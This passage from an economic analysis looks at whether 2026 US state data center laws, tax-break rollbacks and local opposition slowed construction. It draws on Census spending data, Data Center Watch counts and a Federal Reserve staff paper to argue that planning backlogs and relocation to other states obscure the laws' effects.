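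The 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments that the group began tracking in the second quarter of 2026. The group looks for opposition, so it can easily miss projects that nobody objects to, and its figure doesn't show that opponents disrupted half of all large data centers. If the share refers to the number of projects, the group began tracking fewer than 90 that quarter. By comparison, *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, counted 521 new plans in a construction-industry database for the first nine months of 2025, or about 174 a quarter, though those include small data centers.

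None of these figures measures the effect of state laws. If a new electricity tariff made a data center too expensive and the developer quietly dropped it, the project probably wouldn't appear in the count, because nobody had protested. A project that neighbors defeated in a state with no data center law would appear. All six blocked projects in the first report ended locally: developers withdrew four, and local authorities stopped two. (One of the delayed projects, in Alexandria, Virginia, did depend on a state body. The utility commission had yet to decide whether Dominion could build a substation and power lines for it near homes.)

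Data Center Watch warned that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since power supply, tax incentives and the market also affect each project. The lower total in the second quarter of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that new state laws had reduced opposition. Tennessee passed its law on data centers' electricity costs in May, and in the same quarter more than 500,000 people signed a petition against one project in the state.

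### Spending on data center buildings

Spending on data center buildings reached an annual pace of $85 billion in August 2026, up 73% in a year (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*). By October, the 11th straight month of increases, it had reached $105.2 billion, up 93.9%, according to Census Bureau data (Peck, 2026, *Data center boom stays red-hot*).

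An "annual pace" is one month's spending multiplied by 12, so companies spent roughly $8.8 billion in October after seasonal adjustment. The figure covers the buildings but not the servers and racks inside them.

The Census Bureau doesn't adjust these figures for inflation, so higher prices for labor and materials could explain some of the growth. If they explained most of it, other construction spending would probably be rising too. But total US construction spending in September was 2.7% lower than a year earlier, according to the US Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026*, and spending on ordinary offices was falling.

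Other indicators were weaker early in the year. In February, *US Data Center Construction Fell Amid Permit and Power Delays* (Gittelsohn, 2026) reported that construction of new data centers had fallen for the first time since 2020. That may measure capacity under construction rather than spending, since the Census figures were rising by then. The same week, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the 140 projects due to open in 2026 would be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported the estimate, which Sightline attributed to power constraints and equipment shortages as well as opposition. Both reports came out before states had passed most of the 2026 laws, so long delays were already common without those laws.

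By October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described delays and moratoriums as real but "not the whole story". Construction starts are a more useful measure here than spending, because a developer can call off a project more easily before breaking ground than after.

### Why spending can rise while projects stall

The main reason is the time it takes to plan and build a data center. Brandsaas and colleagues found that large data centers, those worth over $250 million, took an average of 15 months to go from plan to construction and another 20 months to finish. At that pace, the large projects under construction in August 2026 entered planning between about September 2023 and May 2025, before any of the 2026 laws. A project first planned in April 2026 would break ground in July 2027 and open in early 2029.

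Rules can affect projects already in planning sooner than that, because developers can still abandon those projects. Rules can also prompt developers to spend sooner. Idaho's limit on water for cooling exempts data centers that began construction before 1 July 2026, which gave developers a reason to start early.

The two dollar figures also measure different things. The $68 billion is the full value of projects, normally including equipment, while the Census figure is a yearly rate of spending on buildings. A rough conversion makes them easier to compare:

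1. The Federal Reserve economists assume that buildings account for about 30% of data center investment, which is $20.4 billion of the $68 billion.
2. Spread over 20 months of construction, that is about $12 billion a year.
3. About 30% of large projects never get built anyway, which leaves between $8 billion and $9 billion a year.

Even if all 45 projects were cancelled and none moved elsewhere, the loss would be about 8% of October's pace, mostly in 2027 and 2028. The real loss should be smaller because many of the projects are only delayed. But these are just one quarter's projects, and several such quarters in a row would matter much more.

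The backlog of plans can hide even a sharp fall in new ones. Developers had more than $1 trillion of data centers in planning in September 2025. Brandsaas and colleagues simulated what would happen if new plans then fell to a quarter of their recent rate. Total investment, including equipment, still reached an annual rate of $357 billion at the end of 2027, about twice their estimate for the end of 2025. If plans kept coming at the same pace, it reached $612 billion. The two scenarios barely differ until late 2026, so one would expect record spending this fall whether or not the new rules were putting developers off.

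Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, expects approved projects to sustain the growth for "the next few quarters", according to Peck. His forecast mostly reflects decisions developers and officials have already made.

### Projects that moved, shrank or stopped

The largest blocked project in Data Center Watch's first report later moved to another site. The developer, Tract, withdrew its $14 billion plan in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, in May 2024 after residents fought the rezoning. Three months later it announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch counts a new proposal on a different site as a separate project, so the $14 billion stayed in the report's $18 billion blocked total.

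DC Blox instead shrank its project near Richmond, Virginia, from up to 195,000 square feet to a 65,000-square-foot building on part of the site that needed no rezoning. State rules that apply only when a developer seeks a rezoning, such as Virginia's new noise study requirement for the largest projects, could encourage similar choices.

Both of those cases involved local zoning. The clearest case involving a state decision is in Deuel County, South Dakota, where Applied Digital dropped a hyperscale project. The news came in early April 2026, soon after the governor signed SB 135, which makes data centers pay the grid costs they cause, but the South Dakota Legislative Research Council attributes the decision to a lack of tax incentives.

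That doesn't prove the law made no difference. A company that hopes for a tax break in a later session has a reason to blame taxes, and higher grid costs may have made it harder to go ahead without one. Gemini, which was planning a hyperscale data center in Sioux Falls under the same state taxes and new law, didn't change its plans. The owner of the state's largest existing facility also expects to expand it to hyperscale size. The missing tax break therefore seems to have decided the outcome of one project but not to have kept the industry out of the state.

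There is some similar evidence from 2025. Data Center Watch concluded that the rollback of tax breaks had contributed to the suspension of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota. Minnesota also passed its law on data centers' power and water that year, so taxes may not have been the only change that worried developers there.

New York's executive order is the strongest example of a state rule directly stopping work, but nobody yet knows how many of the paused projects the state has lost and how many are waiting.

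### Why a lost tax break can matter more than a rule

A sales tax exemption is valuable because most of a data center's cost is equipment. The owner of a hypothetical $2 billion data center, close to the average value of the plans recorded in 2025, would spend $1.4 billion on equipment if it made up 70% of the cost. The table compares a 6% sales tax on that equipment with what some state rules might cost.

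| Item | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Sales tax on the equipment | $84 million, and more whenever it replaces servers |
| Its own substation and power line | $40 million, once (assumed) |
| Initial grid study in Texas | At least $100,000 |
| Maximum fine for not filing Utah's water report | $36,500 a year |

Reporting duties and study fees cost developers very little by comparison. Grid equipment is a real expense, but many developers would have paid part of it anyway, and several of the largest AI companies have pledged to. So a legislature that wanted fewer data centers would usually deter more of them by ending a tax exemption than by requiring another report. A refusal or a long pause is stronger than either, because a developer can't avoid it by paying more.

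Arizona, Maine, Oregon and Washington enacted laws cutting data center tax breaks in the first half of 2026. There is no good evidence yet on whether building has slowed in any of the four states.

Arizona and Oregon should eventually provide the most evidence, since both are among the ten states with the most data centers. But Arizona also passed a law on electricity reporting in 2026, and Washington passed one on power supply, so a slowdown in either state could be due to that law or to the tax change. A slowdown in Oregon would be easier to attribute to the tax change, because Oregon adopted its electricity rules in 2025 and changed only the tax treatment in 2026. In Maine, developers might also stay away because they fear another attempt at a moratorium, after the legislature passed one that the governor vetoed.

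(Ending a tax break doesn't always cost a state much even if a project leaves. If the company would have paid almost no tax, the state mainly loses the jobs and whatever local revenue the project would have brought.)

### Less building, or building somewhere else?

Bernard doubts that studies, modest regulations and smaller tax breaks will do much to slow construction. AI companies need more computing power to justify their valuations, and the technology giants competing with them have plenty of money. These companies will probably pay a higher electricity deposit rather than go without a data center.

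Industry groups predict that strict states will lose investment, and developers were already moving some projects to the Midwest in the spring. The companies also say they need these data centers to get ahead of China in AI, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). If so, they have a strong reason to keep building in the United States, and unwelcome rules in one state would mostly lead them to build in another.

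Both sides could be right, since Bernard is describing the national pace of construction and the industry is describing the effect on a particular state. Deuel County lost a project when Applied Digital withdrew, but national construction wouldn't fall if the company built the same capacity elsewhere. Bernard's view looks stronger for reporting laws and grid charges than for tax breaks, at least at the state level. The industry's view looks strongest for pauses, though a developer may wait for a pause to end.

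The national total would probably fall only if many states adopted strict rules at once, or if developers ran short of something they can't quickly buy, such as grid connections or local approval. With nearly 500 local pauses and bans, local approval may be the more immediate problem.

### The data that would decide it

National spending can't settle the argument, because a project that moves from one state to another leaves the total unchanged. Researchers would need a list of projects showing each one's location, size, planning date and outcome. The Dodge Construction Network database that Brandsaas and colleagues used already records location, value and stage of construction. Researchers would have to add each project's power demand and the state rules that applied to it.

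If modest rules make little difference, new data center plans should grow about as fast in states that have them as in similar states that don't. If the rules drive developers away, plans should fall in the states with rules and rise in the others. Researchers would also need to match withdrawn projects with later ones by the same company. Otherwise they would count a case like Tract's as a $14 billion loss when the developer had only moved to another site in the area.

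Abandoned projects are harder to interpret, because about a third of planned data centers have historically failed, and the yearly share has ranged from about 20% to 45%. In a state with 30 projects, around ten would normally fail, so 13 failures could easily be chance. With 300 projects across many states, a rise from 33% to 45% would mean 36 extra failures, too many to attribute to chance. Researchers would still have to compare states in the same year, since a fall in demand for AI could cause failures everywhere.

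If developers are trying to avoid the electricity laws, an unusual number of new projects should fall just under the size thresholds, which are 75 MW in Oklahoma and 150 MW in Alabama. Local opposition or the general state of the market would not easily explain such a cluster.

A first answer could come in 2027 from data on new plans, but the final outcomes will take longer. The Federal Reserve economists treat a project as abandoned only after four years in planning without a start, so some projects first proposed in 2026 won't have a clear result until 2030. A result may come sooner in New York, when the state's pause ends and the developers behind the proposals in Massena, Lysander and elsewhere decide whether to resume their applications.
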